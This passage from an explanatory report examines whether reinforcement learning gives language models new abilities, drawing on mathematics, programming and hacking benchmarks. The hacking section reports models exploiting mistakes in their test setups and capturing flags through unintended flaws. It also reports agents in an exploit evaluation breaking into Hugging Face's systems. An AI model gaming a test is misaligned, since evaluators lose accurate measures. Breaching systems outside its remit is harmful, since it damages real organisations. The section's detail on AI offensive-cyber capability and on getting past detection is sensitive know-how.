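Here $\eta$ is the step size and $A$ measures how good the attempt was compared with the baseline. The product of the two gradients measures how much the two solutions depend on the same parameter changes. A success on one problem makes the solution to the other more likely if this product is positive and less likely if it is negative. The researchers call the second case negative interference.

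Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama model with 3 billion were trained on about 40,000 mathematics problems. Average success on one attempt rose, but pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps and continued to fall. The interference grew stronger over the same period, and pass@k fell further between two saved versions of a model when the interference between them was stronger.

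A model in RL learns from its own attempts, and most of its successes come from problems it already solves often. It then applies the strategies that work on those problems to problems that need different ones, which it rarely solved before and now solves even less often. Cheng and colleagues used a mathematical model of strategies to predict that RL could have this effect. Nguyen and colleagues found that the usual penalty for moving away from the base model didn't prevent it.

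To fix this, they concentrated training on problems that the model rarely solves and used a different penalty to preserve what it had already learned. Pass@k then rose during training instead of falling. The shrinkage that they and Yue and colleagues observed therefore comes at least partly from the training method, and laboratories may avoid much of it by choosing problems carefully.

### What changes inside the model

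Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for the effects of RL in the internal activity of small Qwen models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into thousands of features, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as a plus sign. They trained a single autoencoder on the model before RL and on versions saved during RL, so that they could follow the same features throughout.

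In the main model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, RL changed the internal activity only slightly, mostly in about ten features and in the last layers. The features that became stronger responded to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks, the edges of formulas and the start of a new step. Those that became weaker more often responded to the content of the problem, such as its objects and units. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

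Much of the measured improvement was in how the model formatted its answers. The reward required a correct number inside a special answer marker. A short run of RL raised the share of problems on which the model did this from 5% to 17.5%. When the researchers ignored the format, the share of correct answers rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. In one example, the original and trained models both reached the right answer, 7, with essentially the same arithmetic, but only the trained model added the marker. The researchers produced about the same improvement without RL by artificially strengthening the same features in the original model.

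They then gave the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 64 attempts at each of 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong with its most likely answer but got right after RL.

| Attempts | Problems solved by the base model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 4 | 60% |
| 8 | 78% |
| 16 | 91% |
| 32 | 97% |
| 64 | 100% |

The base model could already solve all 29 problems, and it solved them about a quarter of the time on a single attempt. The result therefore shows what RL does for easy problems that a model sometimes gets wrong, but not whether RL helps with problems that the base model almost never solves.

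Other results in the same paper suggest that RL plays a larger role. A few worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's score on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost the 76.0% that RL achieved. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised the score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%. Du and colleagues also continued one run for another 2,000 steps, and accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

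They also found a group of features that mattered for the arithmetic itself. Removing these from an RL-trained model lowered its GSM8K accuracy from 35.8% to 24.2%, whereas removing a group of formatting features made almost no difference. Strengthening the arithmetic features in the base model gave it only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that RL had added. These features stayed active throughout the trained model's answer but faded in the base model, so RL may have taught the model to sustain a computation it could already begin.

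Du and colleagues conclude that short RL training mostly brings out existing ability and that longer training can add a modest amount of real reasoning. They also saw formatting features grow stronger in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but their tests of what caused the improvement were inconclusive at those sizes. A model that initially omits the answer marker can also improve easily by learning to include it, a gain that a leading laboratory's model would have made long before.

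### The case for new abilities

Longer training is one way past the limits that Yue and colleagues described. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged RL expanded the range of problems that a model could solve. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) points out that ProRL's successes included artificial reasoning tasks on which the base models did poorly. It also describes experiments by Sun and colleagues (2025) in which RL produced new strategies for families of complex problems.

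Artificial tasks are helpful here because researchers can make up problems whose solutions don't appear in any pretraining text. Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks that required combining functions. As a simple illustration, a model may be able to reverse a word and to double each of its letters, yet fail to do one after the other. They found that RL-trained models could handle combinations that they had not been trained on and that the base model couldn't manage. In Abreu and colleagues' fictional world, imitation alone had done worst at combining known pieces, although those pieces were facts rather than operations.

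Combining familiar skills is arguably a new ability, since most proofs and programs are new arrangements of familiar steps. But these tasks are much tidier than real mathematics, because the available operations are known in advance and the only difficulty is applying them in the right order.

Cai and colleagues tried to get the same kind of gain on competition mathematics. They used five Qwen and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including one distilled from R1. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 attempts at every training problem to find the ones the model rarely or never solved. A stronger teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these, with explicit checks and alternative approaches. The researchers fine-tuned the model on these solutions, then trained it with RL on a wider set of problems, chosen so that the model would solve enough of them at least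 some of the time.

The full procedure raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5. Since the gain appears at 256 attempts, the procedure seems to have extended what the models could do. But the gain can't be attributed to RL alone. Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model can extend a model's range, and Cai and colleagues compared only the starting model, plain RL and their full procedure. They didn't test the full procedure without the teacher or without RL, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The models can't have learned much mathematics from at most 103 solutions each, but they could have learned a habit of checking and changing course that RL then spread.

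The starting scores are also suspiciously low. The model distilled from R1 solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and 16.7% within 256 attempts. A test that cut off long answers or failed to recognise their format could produce scores like these, and some of the improvement would then come from fixing that problem. On Qwen3-8B, plain RL raised pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the full procedure did. The experiment shows that RL with a small amount of guidance can outperform plain RL on average, but it is weak evidence about what RL can discover alone.

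### Problems at the edge of a model's ability

Part of the disagreement comes from not knowing what the base models had already learned. Zhang, Neubig and Yue removed this uncertainty by training their own models from scratch. The models had only 100 million parameters and learned from arithmetic word problems generated by a program. Each problem described a simple setting, such as a zoo or a school, and the number of operations needed to solve it determined its difficulty. A second program checked every step of each solution, so a correct answer reached by guessing didn't count.

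The researchers pretrained the models on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then applied RL with 200,000 samples from a single difficulty range, and repeated the experiment for four different ranges.

| Operations in the test problem | Base model in 128 attempts | Effect of RL |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Solves nearly all | Better on one attempt, no gain at 128 |
| 11–14 | Solves some | Gains at 128 after RL on problems with 11–14 operations |
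| 15–20 | Solves almost none | Gains at 128 after RL on problems with 11–14 operations |

Pass@128 rose by up to 42 percentage points when the training problems were well chosen. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL adds new ability only when pretraining has left room for improvement and the RL problems lie at the edge of what the model can do, where it usually fails but sometimes succeeds. If the problems are too easy, RL only makes the model more consistent, and if they are too hard, the model has no successes to learn from.

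The bottom row is the most informative. The model almost never solved problems with 15 to 20 operations, but it could practise on shorter ones, and what it learned carried over to the longer ones. The shorter problems provided the partial successes that the 20-step calculation showed were necessary. As the model improves, it starts to solve some problems that were previously too hard, and developers can repeat the process with those.

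This explains much of the conflict between the earlier studies. Standard benchmarks resemble much of the text used in pretraining, and a base model may already solve almost all of their problems if given enough attempts. In Cai and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-7B solved 94% of MATH-500 in 256 attempts before any RL, which left little room for improvement. The experiments that found new abilities mostly used tasks that were rare in pretraining data. The explanation fits AIME less well. Qwen2.5-7B solved only 40% of the 2024 problems in 256 attempts, yet Yue and colleagues' base models still overtook the RL-trained ones. This may be partly because most of the RL-trained models had trained on problems easier than AIME's, and partly because of interference.

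Pretraining still has to supply the basic skills. In another experiment, pretraining included problems of up to 20 operations in one setting but only two-operation problems in a second. When the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, RL couldn't teach the models to solve its harder problems. At 1%, it could, even for problems with 20 operations. On the harder problems, the correct solutions were also less similar to those from the first setting, so the models weren't just copying old solutions with new nouns.

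Zhang and colleagues also divided a fixed amount of compute between RL and mid-training, in which the model imitated solutions with 11 to 14 operations. The combination beat RL alone by 10.8 percentage points on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The best split for reliable answers in the 11–14 range, which the examples covered, was mostly imitation with a little RL. As the longest problems went beyond the examples, they benefited most from a lot of RL and a modest amount of imitation.

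In these experiments, the harder tasks are always longer ones. A difficult theorem may need an idea that a model wouldn't get from any amount of practice on shorter proofs, and experiments on models of this size can't show whether RL would find it.

### From small models to leading ones

Apart from R1-Zero, the models in these experiments had between 100 million and 32 billion parameters. A larger base model has more partial skills for RL to build on, which makes new combinations more likely. It also solves more of any standard benchmark before RL begins, which leaves less room for the score to improve. So larger models could show either more or less gain from RL, probably depending on the task.

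The length of training also matters. Nguyen and colleagues saw the range of solvable problems shrink after about 300 steps, and Du and colleagues' main run lasted 600 steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, and developers have greatly increased RL compute since then. Results from short runs are a poor guide to what happens much later in training, especially since format seems to improve first and reasoning more slowly.

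Most of the experiments also used Qwen models. Zhang and colleagues note that RL improves these far more than Llama models, probably because Qwen's developer added a mid-training stage with text similar to RL tasks. Llama models did about as well after comparable mid-training. A finding that RL only brings out existing ability in a Qwen model may therefore reflect how much the model had already learned through imitation.

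Leading laboratories increasingly use RL on long tasks in which a model writes software or operates a computer over many steps. Pretraining data includes few examples of such work, but a capable model will succeed at some of the shorter tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that RL produced new abilities under these conditions, so it probably adds more to these tasks than to school mathematics, even though mid-training now supplies some examples. Human text contains a vast number of attempts to persuade, so by the same reasoning RL should add less to persuasion, though only trials with people can test this.

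## Results in mathematics and programming

Mathematics and programming have an enormous body of human text for a model to imitate and automatic checks that reliably score its output for RL. The strongest systems in these fields use both kinds of training, so their results show what the combination has achieved so far. For a few of these systems, developers have published enough detail to show what each stage of training contributed.

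### AlphaProof, stage by stage

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proves theorems in Lean, a formal language for writing mathematics that lets a program check every step. The user builds a proof by applying tactics, which are commands such as splitting a claim into cases, and after each one Lean shows what is left to prove. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a one-player game in which each tactic is a move. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a tree search adapted from AlphaZero uses both to look for a proof.

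Training began with imitation. The network went through about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text roughly 50 times. It then learned from about 300,000 examples taken from Mathlib, a library of human-written Lean proofs. Each example showed the tactic a person chose at a given point in a proof. This second stage took only about 10 TPU days (a TPU is Google's specialised AI chip).

RL needed far more problems than people had written in Lean. The team therefore fine-tuned Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate problems from ordinary language, starting with about 2,500 translations by experts. The translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, using about 100,000 TPU days of computation. Many of the translations were wrong. In a test on 50 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students, 60%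 were right on the first attempt. But AlphaProof can still practice on a mistranslated problem, because it is still a mathematical statement that can be tested by trying to prove or disprove it.

The main RL stage took about 80,000 TPU days. AlphaProof searched for proofs and disproofs, Lean checked them, and each tactic cost one point, which favoured short proofs. When a tactic split the goal into parts that all had to be proved, only the longest branch counted:

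$$G(s) = -1 + \min_j G(s_j)$$

Here $G(s)$ is the score from position $s$ onwards, and the $s_j$ are the positions the tactic leads to. If a proof starts by splitting into two cases that take 3 and 8 steps, it scores −9. If the cases take 5 and 6 steps, it scores −7, although the total number of steps is the same. The rule therefore encourages AlphaProof to divide problems into parts of similar difficulty.

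The update closely resembles imitation. The team discarded failed attempts and trained the network to predict the tactics in the successful ones. As in AlphaGo Zero, the network learned from what the search found, though a tenth of the training examples still came from the human proofs in Mathlib.

The team also focused AlphaProof's training on statements at the edge of its ability, where Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that RL teaches small language models the most. According to the supplementary tables from Hubert and colleagues, a statement that AlphaProof sometimes proved had ten times the weight of one it kept failing to prove, and 1,000 times the weight of one it had proved 12 times in a row.

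AlphaProof can also train on a single hard problem during a test. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases and possible intermediate steps, and a copy of AlphaProof practises on them while continuing to try the original. It can solve some of the variants before it can solve the original, which gives it successes to learn from.

| Average compute per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
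|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes, search only | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours, search only | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Putnam is a contest for North American undergraduates. The IMO set has 258 problems and leaves out geometry. The largest budget is about 500 TPU days per problem, or about 129,000 TPU days for the whole set, which is more than the main RL stage used.

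For the 2024 IMO, the team froze AlphaProof before the problems came out, and experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand. Some problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini supplied 500 guesses for each, and AlphaProof tried to disprove the wrong ones. It eliminated 99% of them on one problem but only 7% on the hardest. It then proved three of the five problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof took two to three days per solution, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six problems.

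AlphaProof's success rate on problems kept out of training rose throughout the main RL stage and ended far above the level reached by imitating human proofs. This is good evidence that RL added a great deal. Hubert and colleagues don't report a version without pretraining or human proofs, so we can't tell whether RL could have worked without them. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) rebuilt a small version of the system from open data. They consider the imitation stages necessary because producing valid and varied tactics is difficult in itself. Their system used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's compute and solved 50.8% of MiniF2F, a set of mostly high-school contest problems. AlphaProof solves 96.3% with two TPU minutes per problem.

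Kripner and Straka note that Seed-Prover, which builds on a large language model, has a reported score of 99.6% on MiniF2F, matching the best result from AlphaProof's specialised design. They leave open whether small models with search could compete with large language models at equal compute.

### From a hand-built contest system to o3

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a system that relied on human-designed strategies with a later model that had learned its own. It gives ratings from simulated contests on Codeforces, a contest website used by many of the world's best competitive programmers.

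| System | Rating | Percentile of competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not a reasoning model | 808 | 11th |
| o1, trained with RL to reason | 1,673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with further RL on programming | 1,807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi with its hand-built strategy | 2,214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2,724 | 99.8th |

OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the programming equivalent of the IMO. Engineers divided each problem into its scored parts and had the model write 10,000 candidate programs for each part. They grouped programs that gave the same outputs on test inputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for contestants. The system scored 213 points out of 600, close to the middle of the field, while 50 randomly chosen programs would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the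 score rose to 362, just above the gold-medal threshold. So o1-ioi could write gold-medal solutions but failed to select enough of them within 50 submissions. Pass@k measures the same gap between one attempt and many.

OpenAI later gave o3 the same problems without the hand-built strategy, and it scored 396 with 50 submissions. During RL, o3 had learned to check its own work. When it wrote a fast program that was hard to verify, it often also wrote a slow, simple one and compared their outputs. Engineers had designed similar checks for o1-ioi.

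The comparison of o3 with o1 shows that a model can learn to do much of what engineers previously had to design. But OpenAI's conclusion that large-scale RL "alone" can achieve top results is too strong. o3 was also pretrained, and the version that took the IOI test had fresher training data than the one that took the Codeforces test. OpenAI still used a simple rule to select programs, submitting the 50 out of 1,024 on which o3 had spent the most computation. The comparison also can't show how much of o3's lead over o1 came from RL, because OpenAI didn't vary RL while holding everything else fixed.

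### Outscoring the best contestant

In 2026, an AI system outscored every human contestant at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), apparently for the first time. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* that their system scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best contestant scored 498.27. They ran it before the problems became public, under the contestants' time, internet and submission limits, but the run was unofficial and the IOI didn't supervise it. IOI contestants are the world's best school-age programmers, so the result doesn't establish that the system would beat the best adults.

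The researchers first developed their method on the 2025 IOI, where they measured each stage separately. They started from two of NVIDIA's Nemotron models and fine-tuned them on worked solutions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For the smaller, 30-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning on 1.2 million solutions raised the average score on one attempt from 130 to 280, and RL then raised it to 291.

Imitation added 150 points and RL added 11, but this split may understate RL's role, because the worked solutions came from a reasoning model that probably owed much of its ability to RL. The RL stage was also small, with 2,847 training problems, and the researchers kept the version from step 39. Each attempt could run to 255,000 tokens and received a single pass or fail, which they suggest may have limited the gain. The larger, 550-billion-parameter model had no RL at this stage, but it started from a version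 already trained with RLVR.

With one attempt at the 2025 IOI, the two models earned 48.5% and 50.7% of the points, while their teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, earned 55.3%. On another programming benchmark, the smaller model scored 70.7% before RL, slightly above the teacher's 69.5%. Imitation had therefore brought the models to roughly the teacher's level.

The gold-medal scores came from many attempts and feedback during the contest. In each of five rounds, the system wrote up to 200 programs, submitted 10 that differed from one another, and used their scores to write better ones. The larger model's score rose from 344 after the first round to 502 after the fifth. As with AlphaProof, the comparison is between people and a trained model that uses a great deal of computation on each problem.

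### From contests to open problems

Contest mathematics no longer distinguishes well between the best systems. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, that solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam in Lean. Another system, Aristotle, reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO. These contests compare systems with students on problems that the problem setters already knew how to solve.

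Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch AI introduced it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the first was on the original 50 problems and the second on a corrected set of 43. The correction fixed errors in 42% of problems across all FrontierMath tiers, so earlier models may have lost points for right answers. This can explain only part of the rise. The scores also don't show how models compare with mathematicians.

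Open problems are a harder test because their solutions can't already be in the training data. Epoch AI also has a set of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and AI solved 2 of them within a fixed budget. The success rate is lower than on FrontierMath, but the comparison group is much stronger, since a correct solution goes beyond what any mathematician had published. However, some Erdős problems have received little attention, and a specialist might have solved them with a few weeks' work.

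On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it has not released. Many include proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warns that results without a formal proof could contain errors. A Lean proof establishes only that the formal statement is true, so people still have to check that this statement matches the manuscript's claim. AlphaProof's translations show how easily the two can differ. Mathematicians will also need time to judge which results matter. The release is strong evidence that AI can produce new mathematics in quantity, but the number of manuscripts doesn't show how many results have been accepted or how often the model succeeds.

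### New proofs and new theory

Some alignment researchers think these results differ greatly from what RL achieved in Go. In three days of self-play, AlphaGo Zero developed an understanding of the game that surpassed what people had built up over centuries. The new proofs mostly use concepts that mathematicians already have, and a specialist can often follow them without learning a new theory. By contrast, a teenager starting number theory would need years of study to understand the notes she will write as a research mathematician. On this view, models learned their body of theory by imitating people, and RL has so far made small additions to it.

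One reply is that human discoveries also mostly recombine known ideas. The original part of a proof may be a single step, such as seeing that a tool from one field fits a problem in another. By that standard, the new proofs are normal mathematics. The researchers answer that recombination describes one paper but not mathematics as a whole. Over about 200 years, such steps accumulated into theories that a mathematician from the start of that period could not have followed. No language model has yet built anything comparable to these theories, which include the Langlands program, a network of conjectures linking number theory to other fields.

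The disagreement is therefore about whether small steps by models would accumulate in the same way. Current RL does little to encourage this. Rewarding wins in Go reinforces any understanding that helps a player win, but rewarding a proof of a given statement gives no credit for a definition that would make a hundred later proofs easier. Developers could reward such definitions by adding them to the library and measuring how much they helped. Hubert and colleagues recognise the same limit in AlphaProof, which works with a fixed library of concepts. They describe "theory building" as a further challenge and consider it an open question how to give AI a sense of which mathematics is interesting.

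The lack of new theory is thus weak evidence about what RL could do, because nobody has yet trained these systems on a large scale to build theories. The familiar concepts are also weak evidence that the results came mostly from imitation. A system asked to settle human conjectures in human terms will tend to give answers that people can understand, however it was trained. AlphaProof's published proofs are only partly familiar. They are dense, and some use "and" as a variable name, which few people would do, but they rely on theorems from a library that people wrote.

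### Do gains from RL stay narrow?

In his Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, Toby Ord predicted that RL would make models much better at the tasks they train on but improve their other abilities less. DeepMind had hoped that its Atari programs would transfer skills between games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. DeepMind's superhuman Go program couldn't play tic-tac-toe against a child.

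Pretraining used internet text, which covers thousands of subjects that developers never had in mind, from fashion advice to the politics of the Ming dynasty. A better score on one benchmark therefore tended to come with improvements that nobody had tested for, and users of GPT-3 and GPT-4 found abilities that OpenAI hadn't known about. Ord expects fewer such surprises as developers rely more on RL, and thinks progress on targeted benchmarks may mean less than it used to. He presents this as a hypothesis, based on how little information RL provides per token.

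AlphaProof's results vary by subject in a way that fits the prediction.

| Subject | IMO problems translated correctly | IMO problems solved, largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 81.3% | 72.6% |
| Number theory | 76.9% | 75.7% |
| Combinatorics | 33.3% | 20.3% |

AlphaProof was weakest in combinatorics, where the translator had probably produced the fewest faithful practice problems. But combinatorics may be hard to express in Lean, which would lower both AlphaProof's score and the number of faithful problems. Experts needed more than a day to translate one of the 2024 combinatorics problems. The gains from training on variants of the test problems are clearer evidence. AlphaProof had already practised on millions of contest problems, and this training still improved its score by about 15 percentage points.

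In OpenAI's programming study, the gains seemed to spread further. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1. This would count against Ord's prediction if o3's RL training had used only contest problems, but the study doesn't specify the RL tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, and its audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

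ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests performance on unfamiliar tasks more directly. A model has to work out the rules and goals of small interactive games without instructions. People can solve all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored about 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

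Such a fast rise on tasks designed to be unfamiliar is evidence against a strong version of Ord's prediction, in which RL hardly improves performance beyond the training tasks. It is consistent with a weaker version, in which the gains are largest on tasks close to those used in training. Games suit RL well, and developers could have trained on similar ones after the test became public. Better pretraining may also have contributed. The test doesn't measure progress in fashion advice or other subjects that developers have no particular reason to target. A better test would compare a model before and after RL on tasks that independent researchers chose after training had finished.

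### Why finished models can't settle the question

When a laboratory announces that its new model has solved an open problem, outsiders can't tell whether RL taught the model something new or only made it reliable at something the base model could already do occasionally. To find out, they would need the base model and details of the pretraining text and RL tasks, which leading laboratories keep private. Comparing successive models doesn't settle the question, because a new model may differ from the last in its data, size, RL and use of computation.

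Even full disclosure wouldn't always settle how much each stage contributed. When Ficek and colleagues applied RL directly to their smaller model, 30 steps raised its score on the 2025 IOI from 130 to about 149. After fine-tuning, RL raised it from 280 to 291. RL therefore contributed about 19 points or 11, depending on whether fine-tuning came first. If a model needs imitation to earn its first rewards and RL to become reliable, removing either stage would remove the ability, so dividing the credit between them would mean little.

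Either account would also lead us to expect success in mathematics and programming, because these fields have many human examples and solutions that are easy to check. Results on tasks with only one of these features would distinguish the accounts better.

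## Tests of hacking ability

Hacking, like mathematics and programming, has many human examples to imitate and results that a program can check, so a high score on a hacking test doesn't by itself show which kind of training produced the skill. But developers have made direct and conflicting statements about whether they trained their models to hack, and one published experiment measures the gains from imitation and from RL on the same security tasks.

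### Why hacking suits both kinds of training

Attacks on software exploit mistakes in code, and pretraining text contains an enormous amount of code. It also includes public records of past security flaws, the changes that fixed them, and "write-ups" in which people explain how they solved a task in a hacking contest. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) turned such write-ups into simulated records of a model working through each task, and trained models to imitate those records. This didn't require running the original contest software.

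Hacking suits RL at least as well. Beren Millidge, in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), calls it "almost the perfect RLVR task". Models can practise on a huge variety of free software, and checking that an attack worked is much easier than devising one. Laboratories had already built isolated computers in which models practise programming. No person has to take part, so many copies of a model can practise at once.

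Some of the checks are extremely reliable. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic used a standard tool that detects one common class of software error. When they sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs that the model Claude Opus 4.6 had found, all of them were real.

A program can also check many of the intermediate steps in a long attack. ExploitBench, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, divides the work of building a full attack from a known flaw into 16 capabilities and tests each one automatically. Rewarding steps like these would give a model the partial successes that RL needs.

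### How the tests are scored

Most tests take one of two forms. In a capture-the-flag task, named after contests for human hackers, the model has to find a weakness in a small system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. A program then checks the model's answer against the flag. The other form uses a cyber range, a simulated network of several computers, where the model has to combine many steps to reach a goal. Testers record whether it reaches the goal and how far it gets.

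A captured flag proves that the model got in, but not that it did so in the intended way. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitGym, a set of 898 known flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags within a two-hour limit per task, but only 157 of them through the intended flaw. Similarly, in two scenarios on OpenAI's own ranges, GPT-5.3-Codex took advantage of mistakes in the test setup, which OpenAI then fixed. If developers used such a test as a reward, RL would strengthen the unintended solutions too.

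Scores also depend on the number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) counts a range scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts, so a pass doesn't show that the model is reliable.

### The AI Security Institute's results

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. No model could complete AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks before April 2025. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic had announced the model that month and released it only to selected partners. "Expert" refers to the tasks' difficulty, and AISI doesn't give a success rate for human experts on them.

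AISI also built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, from first exploration to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how testers group the steps into nine milestones to measure partial progress. A model can use up to 100 million tokens in one attempt.

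Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview couldn't finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the parts of the network that use ordinary office technology, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

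In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones is weak evidence of progress, because with so few attempts, two equally good versions would show a gap at least that large 37% of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence that the newer version was stronger. AISI doesn't say what Anthropic had changed, but two versions of one model would normally share the same pretraining, so the improvement probably came from later training.

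The human comparison in these ranges is an estimate of how long the work would take a professional. By that estimate, a model can sometimes do two or three days of a professional's work without help. AISI reports no human attempts, so the results don't show whether a model would succeed more often than a professional.

For its shorter tasks, AISI has a better human baseline. It timed experts on more than a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. From these times and the models' success rates, it calculates a time horizon, the length of task, in expert time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the best models over time:

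$$h(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

Here $h_0$ is the time horizon at the start, $t$ is the number of months since then, and $d$ is the doubling time. In November 2025, AISI estimated $d$ at 8 months, which makes the time horizon 2.8 times longer each year. By February 2026, it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which makes the time horizon 5.9 times longer each year. AISI reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

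How much better is unclear, because the test has too few tasks that are hard for these models. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare them with older ones. Without this limit, their success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The earlier trend is more robust, since leaving out any one model still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The doubling time is also close to the 4.2 months that AISI calculates for software tasks from the results of METR, a research non-profit.

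The 4.7-month trend starts in late 2024, when reasoning models trained with large amounts of RL appeared. The timing fits the idea that RL accelerated progress, but models also improved in other ways over the same period, including their pretraining and use of software tools.

### Networks without defenders

In both AISI ranges, the model starts with access to the network. Nobody is defending the network, it lacks some common security software, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. OpenAI's ranges mostly have the same limits. They also contain less clutter than a network in everyday use, so the right path is easier to find.

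Active defence could make a long attack much less likely to succeed. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each of 32 steps, an attacker who made no other mistakes would finish only 19% of the time. In practice the chance would vary from step to step, but a model that has never had to avoid attention might set off alarms at far more than 5% of steps.

The few available results suggest that avoiding detection is harder for models than moving through a network. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-5.3-Codex on several kinds of task for OpenAI. The model succeeded on 86% of network attacks and 53% of tasks that required getting past detection and other defences. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 68% and 52%, so nearly all the improvement was in network attacks. However, Irregular ran the earlier model with different software, which may have affected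 the comparison.

Other features of the tests make models look weaker than they are. Mythos Preview kept making progress up to AISI's 100-million-token limit, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more tokens. A criminal can also try many networks and break into the one with the weakest defenses. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

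Agents have also shown hacking ability outside the tests. In July 2026, agents taking the ExploitGym evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) discusses the incident.

### From "High" to "Critical" at OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, sets two thresholds for hacking, neither of which compares the model with a human group. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to hacking on a large scale. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches "Critical" if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them. It also reaches "Critical" if it can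 plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from only a general goal.

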